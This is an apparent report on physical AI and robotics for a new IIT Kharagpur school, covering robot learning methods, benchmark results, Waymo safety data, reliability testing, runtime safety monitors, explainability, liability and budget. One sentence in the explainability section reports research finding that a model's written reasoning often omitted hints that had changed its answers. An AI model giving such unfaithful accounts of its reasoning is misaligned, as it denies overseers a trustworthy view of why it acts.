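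Suppose the demonstrated movement for one joint is 0.4 and the random number is −0.6. In training, the software mixes the two in varying proportions, and the network learns to predict the difference, 0.4 − (−0.6) = 1. When the robot is working, it has no demonstration, so the software starts from the random number alone. If that number is −0.6 and the network predicts a difference of 1 at each of five steps, adding one-fifth of the prediction each time gives −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2 and finally 0.4. A different random start could lead to the path around the other side of the bowl. A robot with two six-jointed arms needs 600 such numbers for every chunk, not counting its grippers.

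Other companies send commands faster. Figure's *Helix* describes a slow model that interprets the scene and the goal, paired with a fast one that sends 200 commands a second. NVIDIA's GR00T N1, a humanoid robot model released in March 2025, uses a similar split, with the slow part running 10 times a second and the fast part 120. The split lets the robot keep moving while a large model works out what to do next.

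### What the models learn from

Remote-control demonstrations are valuable because they record exactly which commands went with which images, but an hour of data takes at least an hour of someone's work. AgiBot, a Shanghai company, used about 100 robots to record more than a million demonstrations of 217 tasks, and made the demonstrations public in 2025. According to Li (2026), in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, the American company Generalist had more than 500,000 hours of real-world data by April 2026, as many hours as 250 people work in a year.

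A well-known weakness of copying is that a small error can put the robot's hand somewhere no demonstrator's hand ever was. The network has little training data for that position, so it is likely to make a larger error. Training data should therefore include examples of things going wrong. Ai and colleagues used failed attempts and clumsy demonstrations as well as good ones, and labelled each with the time taken, a quality score from one to five, and any mistakes. When the robot is working, the prompt specifies a quality of five and no mistakes.

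Researchers tested the labels on laundry folding. They ranked the demonstrations by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% and 100%, each with and without labels. Adding poorer demonstrations could make the robot worse without labels, but with them performance kept improving as the dataset grew, even though the average quality of the data fell. In another experiment, removing the most varied fifth of the robot data hurt performance on new tasks much more than removing a random fifth. A company with fewer hours of data could therefore do better than a larger rival if its recordings covered more kinds of task.

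Robots can also learn by trial and error. Physical Intelligence used reinforcement learning to train specialist models for making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes. It then trained π0.7, a general model, on recordings of robots running those specialist models. π0.7 roughly matched each specialist's performance, and it was faster at building boxes and folding the most difficult laundry.

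Videos of people are much cheaper to collect, but they don't include motor commands, and human hands differ from robot grippers. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes a partnership with Brookfield, a property company with more than 100,000 homes, to gather first-person video of people in everyday surroundings. Figure reports that its robots learned to navigate cluttered real spaces from such video alone.

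### Simulation and the gap to reality

Reinforcement learning is much safer in a simulator, where a virtual robot can fall over a million times without breaking. Training might reward the robot for staying upright or reaching a target. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* says the company trained the lowest layer of its humanoid's controller, which handles balance and coordination, entirely in simulation, using more than 200,000 virtual environments at once. If each ran in real time, one hour would give the robot about 23 years of practice.

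A robot trained in simulation usually performs worse in the real world. This simulation-to-reality gap exists because the simulator models something inaccurately, such as the friction of a floor, the delay in a motor or the way cloth folds. Engineers narrow the gap through domain randomisation, which means varying the simulated conditions at random. The robot then has to learn a way of moving that works across the whole range of conditions, which should include those of the real world.

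For example, a robot might learn in simulation to lift a 0.3-kilogram glass between two fingers. The glass weighs about 2.9 newtons, so each finger must press with at least 2.9/(2μ) newtons, where μ is the coefficient of friction. If the simulator always uses μ = 0.8, 1.8 newtons is enough, and the robot might learn to press with 2.5. A wet glass with μ = 0.3 needs 4.9 newtons, so the robot would drop it. If the engineers vary μ between 0.3 and 1, the robot has to press harder or learn to tighten its grip when the glass slips. Pressing harder is easier to learn, but the same grip might crush a paper cup. The range of simulated conditions should include those the robot will meet, but too wide a range can make the robot needlessly forceful or slow.

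In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, trained an object detector only on simulated images with unrealistic random textures, and it located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres. Two years later, OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to solve a Rubik's cube. The real hand succeeded 60% of the time when the solution needed 15 rotations, but only 20% on the hardest scrambles.

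Simulated demonstrations can also supplement real ones. For GR00T N1, NVIDIA generated 780,000 artificial demonstrations in 11 hours, equivalent to about 6,500 hours of human work, and reported that combining them with real data improved performance by 40%. Walking is better suited to simulation than housework because the contact between a rigid foot and a hard floor is much easier to calculate than the movement of a towel in a pile.

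### Results in homes and factories

Google DeepMind released two generations of robot model in the second half of 2026. In July, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presented a model that controls a humanoid "from feet to fingertips". *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (Constantin, 2026) noted that its dexterity still lagged. On 10 November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the next version, which was meant to improve dexterity, reliability and safety. Google tested it on more than 200 tasks, according to *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (凤凰网, 2026). Success rates were 30% to 100% higher than the earlier model's, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster.

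Figure ran the most demanding test of robots in unfamiliar surroundings. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), described how the company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put its robots to work there without any new training. The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that an attempt counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. Figure also tested a version of the model trained without its data on human behaviour.

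Physical Intelligence tested whether π0.7 could transfer a skill to a different robot body. The company had collected most of its laundry data on small, light arms and none on the UR5e, a longer and heavier industrial arm. It then tested π0.7 on folding a shirt with two UR5e arms. Ten operators, who averaged 375 hours of remote-control experience but had never folded a shirt with these arms, tried the same task.

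| Model | Task | Success | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helix 2.5 (Figure) | Whole household tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes | 56% | 9% without human-behaviour data |
| π0.7 (Physical Intelligence) | Folding a shirt with unfamiliar arms | 80% | 80.6% for expert operators |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 (Google DeepMind) | Closing a toolbox | 93% | 0% for the earlier model |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Moving a hanging mug to a table | 75% | 29% for the earlier model |
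| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | 52% | 0% for the earlier model |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Work on a Mercedes production line | 96% | None given |
| GEN-1 (Generalist) | Several simple tasks, on average | 99% | 64% for the earlier model |

The human operators in the comparison were controlling an awkward machine for the first time, and any of them could have folded the shirt by hand in seconds. But the comparison shows that π0.7 adapted to the new arms about as well as an expert did. For example, it gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits the UR5e, although the operators who recorded the original demonstrations had often tilted the gripper.

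The Mercedes result is probably the most useful commercially, but a 96% success rate means one failure in every 25 attempts. On a line that handles one part a minute, a worker would have to step in more than twice an hour unless the robot could correct its own mistakes.

Newer models also need less teaching. Li reports that Generalist's GEN-1.5, released in August 2026, can attempt a task after one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training. In one test, researchers had taught a robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush. When they replaced the brush with a banana, the robot swept with that instead. Given a dustpan, it used its other hand to push the blocks onto the pan and then tipped them into the bowl. π0.7 can learn a longer job, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, if a person talks it through each step. Physical Intelligence then trained a second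 model on these spoken instructions so that it could give them in the person's place, and the robot did about as well.

The percentages in the table cannot be used to rank the companies' models against each other, because the tasks are different. Independent benchmarks give several models the same test. Academic laboratories started one of these, RoboArena, in 2025. Evaluators at seven institutions choose their own tasks and compare pairs of models without knowing which is which, and the first round included more than 600 comparisons. The BEHAVIOR Challenge, run by researchers at Stanford, sets 50 long household tasks in a simulated home. The winning entry in 2025, which was based on an earlier Physical Intelligence model, scored 26%, including credit for partly finished tasks. That score is a year old, and the latest models would probably do much better.

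### Why long tasks are hard

If a robot succeeds at each step 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it will complete a 50-step task about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). At 96% per step, the figure is 13%. To complete 95% of 50-step tasks, it would need to succeed at about 99.9% of steps.

This calculation assumes that any error ruins the task, but a robot that drops a sock can pick it up again. If it noticed and repaired nine out of ten errors, a 99% success rate per step would become 99.9%, and it would finish 95% of 50-step tasks instead of 60%. Learning to recover can therefore improve task completion as much as making one-tenth as many mistakes, although recovery takes extra time and some errors, such as breaking a glass, can't be undone.

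There is good evidence that current robots can recover from some errors. When Figure's robot picked up several towels at once, it put the extra ones back. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents a Google model that supervises a robot by watching video of its work. If a ball slips from the robot's hand, the system adjusts the movement instead of starting again, according to *Google улучшает самостоятельность роботов с помощью Gemini Robotics 2*. The model is about 90% accurate at picking out critical moments, such as when a cup of coffee is full. At that accuracy, it will sometimes miss an error or interrupt a robot that is doing well.

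Figure's 56% success rate is more informative than videos of individual recoveries because it counts finished tasks, including those in which the robot corrected errors. If making a bed took 20 independent steps, that rate would mean about 97% of steps succeeded, after any corrections. That is impressive in an unfamiliar bedroom, but a household would still have to remake the bed nearly half the time.

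Developers reduce the remaining errors one job at a time. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a routine in which a company collects demonstrations, trains a model, tests it and uses the failures to decide what to record next. Almond, a robotics company, took four days to train its robot to smooth the edges of parts used in the robot's own assembly. An autonomous wheel loader with nobody inside loads a dump truck on a commercial job in Utah. Most of the early users ran the model over the internet, and some had trouble with their connections. A robot that plans only a second ahead has no movements left to carry out if an interruption lasts longer than that.

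### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis offer the most public evidence about the safety of autonomous systems. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs the largest American service. Its cars are Level 4, meaning they drive without human help but only in certain areas or conditions. They completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

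By then Waymo's cars had driven about 271 million miles (436 million kilometres) without a human driver. Waymo calculated that they had been in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over that distance, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). These figures imply about 185 such crashes, compared with roughly 1,026 for human drivers. Waymo put the reduction in serious crashes at 95%, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

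The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body, also compared automated cars' crashes with those of human drivers. Companies must report even minor bumps involving automated cars to the federal government, but drivers often don't report theirs to the police, so the raw counts are not comparable. For *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They judged only 22% of the automated cars' crashes to be reportable or possibly reportable.

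On this basis, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. Critics have suggested that cautious driverless cars might cause rear-end collisions by braking unexpectedly. If they do, the effect was too small to offset whatever made such collisions rarer.

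The IIHS result is based on only about 64 Waymo crashes over about 50 million miles. 凤凰网's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026) lists several other limits. The data ran from 2021 to 2024 and excluded motorways, which Waymo's cars did not use. Half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 miles an hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, which helps explain why Waymo's crashes were milder. A larger share of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, but this may be because the cars did more of their driving at night.

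Waymo's cars are empty for nearly half of their miles, which lowers the number of injuries without making the driving any better. This has much less effect on the IIHS figure, which counts crashes whether or not anyone was injured.

Insurers want more detail before they price driverless miles differently. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that an American insurers' association has asked for claims data on crash frequency, causes and repair costs. Deaths are too rare at the present mileage to show precisely how Waymo's death rate compares with that of human drivers, but two different methods point to a large reduction in ordinary crashes on the streets where Waymo operates. This result may not apply to other companies. Tesla had only about 380,000 driverless miles by late July 2026.

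### Indian roads

These crash reductions can't be assumed to apply in India, because they vary widely even among American cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). In Austin it was slightly higher, though Waymo had driven too few miles there for a meaningful comparison. Phoenix has wide, straight roads and little rain, whereas San Francisco is dense and hilly. Kolkata differs from San Francisco far more than Phoenix does.

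On many Indian roads, cars share the space with motorcycles, auto-rickshaws, handcarts, pedestrians and cattle, and drivers often ignore the lane markings. In 2018, researchers at IIIT Hyderabad released the India Driving Dataset, 10,000 labelled images from roads in and around Hyderabad and Bengaluru. Leading image-recognition methods were much less accurate on it than on Cityscapes, a similar collection of images from mostly German streets. Perception has improved greatly since then, and more Indian data would improve it further. Predicting what road users will do may be harder than perceiving them, for example when three motorcyclists are squeezing through the same gap.

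Some advantages of self-driving cars should apply in India too, since a computer can't be drunk, asleep or distracted by a phone. India has more to gain from this than most countries. About 173,000 people died on its roads in 2023, nearly 45% of them on two-wheelers. But if a self-driving car keeps a safe distance from the vehicle in front, other drivers may keep filling the gap, so that the car either barely moves or has to drive more aggressively than its designers intended. A fair test would also need a reliable crash rate for human drivers, and many minor crashes in India are never reported to the police.

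Politics may matter as much as engineering for autonomous vehicles in India. In 2023, the transport minister, Nitin Gadkari, said he would never allow driverless cars because they would take drivers' jobs. Mines, ports and farms are more likely places to start, since the operator can control who enters and how fast vehicles go. The wheel loader in Utah does the kind of work needed in eastern India's coal and iron-ore mines, some of which are within a few hours of Kharagpur.

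### Robots and vehicles at Kharagpur

IIT Kharagpur's largest robotics partnership is with Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), which announced the Kolkata research centre on 28 November 2024 (TCS, 2024). The centre's laboratories cover sensing and communications, edge computing and analytics, and robotics and visual computing. Edge computing, which runs software on or near a machine instead of in a distant data centre, would help robots like those that had trouble with their internet connections.

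More than 150 TCS scientists were due to work at the centre, which is in the institute's research park, more than 100 kilometres from the main campus. IIT Kharagpur says TCS will fund joint research programmes and hold workshops where its scientists and the institute's professors work on problems from mining, agriculture, manufacturing and other industries. The centre is a promising source of projects and visiting lecturers for the Gupta school, but it is less useful as a place for undergraduates to practise every week.

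Dilip Kumar Pratihar, in IIT Kharagpur's mechanical engineering department, has worked for many years on walking robots and on learning methods for controlling them. The surgical programme with the Intuitive Foundation adds expertise in a field where a robot's mistakes can be fatal. Student-run groups work on drones, football-playing robots and autonomous ground vehicles, and the ground vehicle group has entered an international competition in Michigan. In the mid-2010s, students also developed a bicycle, intended for people with disabilities, that could travel to its user without a rider.

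This work is smaller in scale than the companies', and a university can't record half a million hours of demonstrations. It can instead use existing models and data, since Physical Intelligence has released its earlier models π0 and π0.5 for others to adapt and AgiBot's demonstrations are public. Students with two small robot arms could record a few hours of demonstrations, train one of these models on a task such as sorting laboratory glassware, and count how often it fails when someone moves a lamp or wets the glass.

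## What "reliable, explainable and responsible" would require

IIT Kharagpur has not said how it would judge whether the school's AI is "reliable, explainable and responsible". Reliability is the easiest of the three to measure, although showing that failures are rare takes far more testing than robot researchers usually do. Explanations can help engineers find faults, but there is less evidence that they help users notice a wrong answer. Responsibility depends on law and safety standards as well as engineering, and India's rules for robots are incomplete.

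### How many tests are enough

If students test a glassware-sorting arm 50 times and it never fails, its true failure rate could still be almost 6%. If the arm fails with probability p on each attempt, independently of the others, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest failure rate that would still produce such a run at least 5% of the time. That rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n faultless trials, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below this value.

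The exact limits for 20 and 50 trials appear in *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026). The same formula gives the other limits.

| Faultless trials | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 20 minutes |
| 50 | 5.8% | 50 minutes |
| 300 | 1% | 5 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 500 hours |

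Five hundred hours is about three weeks of nonstop testing. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 47,000 trials. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses an exact version of this calculation that allows for any number of failures. Engineers don't need to know how the model works to use this method. They choose the highest failure rate they will accept, run the tests, and approve the system only if the calculated upper limit on its failure rate is below that.

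Most robot tests are much smaller. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, uses ten trials per task, so a measured success rate of 90% is uncertain by about 19 percentage points. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), if two robots have 20 trials each and one scores 18 points higher, the higher scorer still has more than a one-in-ten chance of being the worse robot. Such samples can guide research but are far too small to show that a machine is safe beside people.

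Automation makes long tests more practical. Gao and colleagues describe AutoEval, a robot station that resets its own equipment and scores its own attempts. It can open and close a drawer about 850 times a day, so 30,000 attempts would take about five weeks. However, its developers accept a scoring program once it is more than 95% accurate. Even a program that misjudged only one attempt in 1,000 would make about 30 mistakes in 30,000 attempts. That is too many to verify a failure rate of one in 10,000 unless people checked the recordings.

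Engineers can also combine a few real trials with many simulated ones, as in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025). *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* puts the reduction in real trials at up to a quarter if the simulated and real results agree closely, and at zero if they are unrelated. Scoring partial progress reduces the number of trials more, by about 45%, but it is mainly useful for comparing robots because partial scores provide little information about rare accidents.

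The 3/n rule applies only to conditions like those in the test. In one benchmark that Gao and colleagues cite, changing the camera's position cut a robot model's success rate from 95.3% to 16.8%. *Physical AI*, the government magazine issue by Yadav and colleagues, lists unreliable power, extreme temperatures and dust as conditions in India that training data rarely includes.

Nearly identical trials also provide less evidence than the same number of varied ones. Suppose the students have the arm pick up each of 100 glasses 300 times. If its success depends entirely on the shape of the glass, the 30,000 trials count as only 100 independent tests, and the arm could still fail on up to 3% of glasses.

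### Overriding the learned controller

Engineers can reduce the amount of testing needed by letting another system override the learned model. In a Simplex architecture, the learned model is a capable but unverified controller that runs the machine in normal operation, and a monitor switches control to a simple, verified backup when the machine approaches an unsafe state. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) gives emergency braking, hovering and restricted speed as examples of backup actions.

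A delivery robot moving down a hospital corridor at 2 metres per second needs 1.4 metres to stop if its monitor and brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond and braking then reduces its speed by 2 metres per second every second. It travels 0.4 metres before the brakes act and another metre while slowing down. If the backup always brakes before a stationary obstacle is closer than 1.4 metres, the robot won't hit it, however badly the learned model has chosen the route. Engineers can check the brakes, the distance sensor and the arithmetic without testing every decision the model might make.

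This guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- **The physical limits are right.** On a wet floor that halves the braking force, the robot needs 2.4 metres. It would hit an obstacle 1.4 metres away at about 1.4 metres per second.
- **The monitor can detect the danger.** If the monitor and the learned model use the same camera, a smear on the lens could blind both, so *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends different algorithms or sensors.
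- **A safe action is available.** Braking is usually safe for a delivery robot, but a surgical robot may not be able to stop safely halfway through a cut.

An override can also stop a robot needlessly. The learned controller may operate only where engineers have shown that the backup can recover, and they may underestimate that region. Another design, the safety filter, adjusts each unsafe action instead of handing over control, but can make the machine switch rapidly back and forth. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) gave a mobile robot several backups and recalculated each backup's safe region as conditions changed. The robot stayed safe when the team introduced faults, and the override also worked with a controller trained by copying demonstrations.

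In principle, engineers could retrain the learned controller without redoing the safety argument, because that argument covers only the monitor and the backup. This would suit robots whose models change every few months. But *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that a common way of certifying these systems breaks the conditions that make this retraining safe. A hospital should therefore not assume that a new model is safe just because it has the same monitor and backup.

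### Knowing when the model is unsure

A robot can also avoid some failures by asking for help when it is unsure. Suppose it would fail at 4 of every 100 jobs. If it asks for help with 8 of the 100, including 3 it would have failed, it fails only once in the remaining 92. A person has to step in 8 times, which may be worthwhile if a failure would ruin a blood sample.

This works only if the robot's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. When a calibrated model gives answers with 90% confidence, about 90% of them are correct. Neural networks are often overconfident, but engineers can correct this with examples not used in training.

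One method, conformal prediction, gives a statistical guarantee. Suppose software estimates the distance to a person, and engineers compare 99 of its estimates with careful measurements. They sort the errors from smallest to largest, and the 95th is 12 centimetres. The next error then has at least a 95% chance of being 12 centimetres or less, provided the new case comes from the same range of conditions as the other 99. The robot can keep an extra 12 centimetres away to allow for the error.

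That 95% is an average over all the cases. The software might be right 99% of the time in daylight and much less often at dusk, or all the measurements might come from a well-lit laboratory. A robot that makes ten estimates a second would be off by more than 12 centimetres about 30 times a minute. Zheng and colleagues recommend using uncertainty to decide when to restrict a learned controller, but caution that a threshold chosen from tests does not formally guarantee safety.

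### Chakraborty's argument against the black box

The institute's director, Suman Chakraborty, set out his view of AI before India's international AI summit in February 2026. Chakraborty (2026), in *India's moment to re-engineer AI for human impact*, drew on his own work on medical devices. Together with his remarks about the Gupta school, the article supports an argument with four steps:

1. In medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous, people must be able to trust an AI system and hold someone accountable for it.
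2. A model that learns only from data needs many labelled examples and may fail in new conditions. For instance, it might work in a large hospital but not in a district clinic with poorer images.
3. Building in knowledge of physiology, fluid flow and heat transfer reduces the need for data. It also makes the model easier to interpret, more robust and easier for regulators to accept.
4. Professionals should therefore combine algorithms with scientific knowledge of their field instead of treating AI as a black box.

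The case that building physics into a model reduces the data it needs is strong when measurements are scarce and the equations are reliable. The case that it makes the model more robust is weaker, because physics-informed networks can fail badly even on simple equations. The claim that it makes the model easier to interpret is only partly true.

Chakraborty's oral cancer detector calculates blood flow from a thermal image, and a doctor can understand that figure and judge whether it is plausible. But Shaastra reported that the diagnosis also depends on what the system learned from doctors' observations. The physics therefore explains how the device estimated blood flow, but not why it classified one patient's tissue as precancerous and another's as healthy.

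In some models, the internal numbers also have a physical meaning. A researcher quoted in Perimeter Institute's *Solving AI's black box* proposes using a known theory to constrain the "knobs and switches" inside a neural network, so that scientists know its parameters completely. The method is meant for tightly controlled situations, such as a pendulum or a particle-physics problem, and is less suited to a hospital patient, for whom no complete theory exists.

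Physics can also help scientists examine a model after training. In 2026, Sarika Jalan and her doctoral student Dishant Sisodia at IIT Indore studied a model that predicts tipping points, where a system suddenly changes its behaviour. They compared the model's internal activity with the physical systems it had learned to imitate. The two matched closely, even in subtle statistical changes just before a crisis, according to Free Press Journal's *IIT Indore scientists crack open AI's black box*. This suggests that the model had learned the systems' underlying rules rather than simply recalling patterns. However, the researchers could make this comparison only because they already knew how those systems behave.

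### Whether explanations help users

Even an accurate explanation may not improve a user's decisions. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written descriptions and chest X-rays. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. An accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if it also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its answer. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. With highlighting, the drop was 9.1 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance, even though some of the highlighted areas had nothing to do with the disease.

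This is strong evidence against assuming that doctors will use an explanation to catch a faulty model. Highlighted pixels are a crude explanation, and an estimate of blood flow might be more useful because doctors already know how to interpret it. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI, and found that explanations made no significant difference to how well the two performed together.

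A robot that explains itself in words could also give the wrong reason, so a fluent explanation doesn't prove why it acted. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to questions and looked at cases where the hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25% of those cases. Newer models may do better.

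The philosopher Alex John London has argued that, in medicine, accuracy can matter more than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it relieved pain and fever. They still often lack a full explanation for treatments that trials have shown to be effective. On this view, a hospital should prefer an opaque device that finds 95% of cancers to an explainable one that finds 85%, if both give equally few false alarms.

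However, a model can score well on tests by behaving in the wrong way. In the 1990s, American researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One model, which used readable rules, learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. This was true in the records, but only because hospitals had sent those patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the rule to send asthma patients home could have killed some of them. Further testing on the same records would not have exposed the danger, but a doctor reading the rule could see it immediately.

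Explanation is therefore most valuable when tests can't reproduce the conditions of use. A glassware-sorting arm can fail thousands of times without doing much harm, so its developers can rely mainly on testing. A cancer detector needs large clinical trials and a way for its designers to inspect what it has learned. To show that the detector's explanations also help doctors, the school could give doctors a mix of right and wrong diagnoses, with and without explanations. With explanations, doctors should reject more of the wrong diagnoses without rejecting more of the right ones.

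### Who answers for an injury

India has no special law on injuries caused by AI or robots, so liability depends partly on who was hurt. If a factory robot crushes a worker's hand, employee-compensation law normally makes the employer pay, even if the employer was not at fault. A family injured by a household robot could claim under the Consumer Protection Act of 2019, which makes manufacturers liable for defects in design, production or warnings. That Act generally doesn't cover goods bought for a commercial purpose, so a visitor injured by the factory robot would probably have to prove negligence, meaning that someone had failed to take reasonable care.

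Indian courts can also impose a stricter duty. After a 1985 gas leak in Delhi, the Supreme Court held in *M. C. Mehta v. Union of India* that a company running a hazardous or inherently dangerous industry must pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. A court might apply this rule to a driverless truck in a mine, but probably not to a small sorting arm.

Learned models make negligence harder to prove. Suppose a company adapts a free robot model using its own recordings, a contractor installs the arm, and a worker later moves a lamp, which interferes with the arm's camera. If an accident follows, each could blame the others. Investigators would need the model version, the camera images, the model's commands and a record of whether the override activated. A school that wants to call its systems responsible should save this information from the first trial and decide beforehand who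 is authorized to stop the machine.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes claims easier for products sold from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume there was one, as long as the injured person shows it was likely. Indian claimants have no equivalent rule, so good records matter even more.

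### Safety standards

Standards help courts and buyers judge whether a manufacturer took reasonable care. The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including its tools, fences and controls. The 2025 edition, the first major revision since 2011, clarifies how reliable safety functions such as emergency stops must be. It also adds cybersecurity requirements, since an attacker who changes a robot's speed limit could injure someone.

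The revision also brings in 2016 guidance on robots that share a space with people. The guidance suggests limits on how hard a robot may press against different parts of the body, such as 140 newtons for a trapped hand. Engineers can measure this force directly, even if a neural network controls the robot's movements. But a robot can meet all these limits and still hand a nurse the wrong medicine, so reliability tests are needed as well as safety standards.

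Walking robots need different safety rules from factory arms. Cutting the power usually makes a factory arm safe, but a two-legged robot without power falls over, possibly onto someone nearby. It may have to crouch or sit down before the power is cut, and its balancing software must keep running while it does. An ISO group has been drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively.

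India has adopted much of the international work on standards. The Bureau of Indian Standards has issued 73 standards on robotics and industrial automation, according to Yadav and colleagues. They include both parts of the 2025 revision, published as IS 10218, and standards for personal care robots and for medical equipment with some autonomy. The bureau is still working on standards for surgical robots, the safety of industrial mobile robots and the movement of legged service robots. Most Indian standards are voluntary unless a government order or a contract makes them compulsory.

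In the same magazine, Rohit Gupta, chief technology officer at the Principal Scientific Adviser's office, writes that India does not yet have a mature framework for the standards, safety and liability questions that robots will raise. The national robotics strategy is still a draft. The magazine also calls for ethical governance of autonomous systems in line with international standards, and notes that India's 2023 data protection law safeguards personal data. That law would help a patient whose scans were leaked, but it would not cover injuries caused by a robot.

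China published a national framework for humanoid and other embodied robots in early 2026, with input from more than a hundred institutions. Its six parts range from components and complete machines to safety and ethics. The framework organises the standards China intends to write, but doesn't establish who is liable for an injury. Gupta expects China to do what it did with high-speed rail and 5G, which was to set a standard at home, produce at scale and then export the standard with the product. Indian hospitals and factories could then be buying robots built to Chinese safety rules before India has finished its own.

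The Bureau of Indian Standards already involves universities in its standards work. At a national workshop in April 2026, it reviewed the gaps in its AI and robotics standards. The Gupta school could contribute measurements that standards committees need, such as how far a robot slides on a wet hospital floor or how often a walking robot falls when someone presses its stop button.

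## What ₹35 crore can buy, and what India needs

₹35 crore could equip a good teaching laboratory and support a small research group for several years. It could do little about India's dependence on imported robot parts, which is mainly a problem for factories and long-term investors to solve. Spent evenly over five years, the money would provide ₹7 crore a year. If the institute invested it as an endowment, a fund that keeps its capital and pays out part of the return, it would provide ₹1.4 crore a year at a payout of 4%.

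IIT Kharagpur has not said which it intends. *IIT Kharagpur To Establish India's First Physical AI School*, the news agency report in Free Press Journal, calls the sum an "investment" but does not divide it among buildings, equipment, running costs and an endowment.

### The price of people and machines

The table gives rough costs before tax and import duty. A lakh is 100,000, so 100 lakh make a crore.

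| Item | Approximate cost | Number for ₹7 crore | Number for ₹1.4 crore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant professor, one year | ₹23 lakh | 30 | 6 |
| Professor, one year | ₹37 lakh | 18 | 3 |
| Doctoral student, one year | ₹4.8 lakh | 145 | 29 |
| Research robot arm | ₹37 lakh | 18 | 3 |
| Humanoid for research or teaching | ₹9–14 lakh | 50–76 | 10–15 |
| Humanoid for industrial work | ₹64–83 lakh | 8–10 | 1–2 |
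| Computing server with eight AI chips | ₹2.8 crore | 2 | Half of one |

The humanoid prices come from an interview with Sangeet Kumar, a co-founder of the Indian robot maker Addverb, in the government magazine *Physical AI*. He put the cheaper models at $10,000 to $15,000 and industrial ones at $70,000 to $90,000. He thought Addverb might sell its own for $25,000 to $35,000 once volumes grew.

The other figures are estimates. On the 2016 government scale, basic pay at an IIT starts at ₹101,500 a month for a regular assistant professor and ₹159,100 for a professor. The table adds an inflation allowance of about 60%, a housing allowance and the employer's pension contribution. At rates set in 2023, doctoral students receive ₹37,000 a month for two years and ₹42,000 a month for the next three, a total of ₹24 lakh. The arm is a UR5e, which costs about $40,000 and is the model Physical Intelligence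 used in its shirt-folding test. The server has eight NVIDIA H100 chips and costs about $300,000.

Suppose the school spent ₹7 crore a year and hired eight assistant professors and 30 doctoral students. They would cost about ₹3.3 crore a year, leaving ₹18.6 crore over the five years. Ten arms and two servers would take about half of that. The rest would have to cover technicians, sensors, repairs and space. By the sixth year the money would be gone, but the professors would still have permanent posts. The education ministry's grant normally pays permanent teachers at IITs, so the plan would be much safer if the ministry funded the posts.

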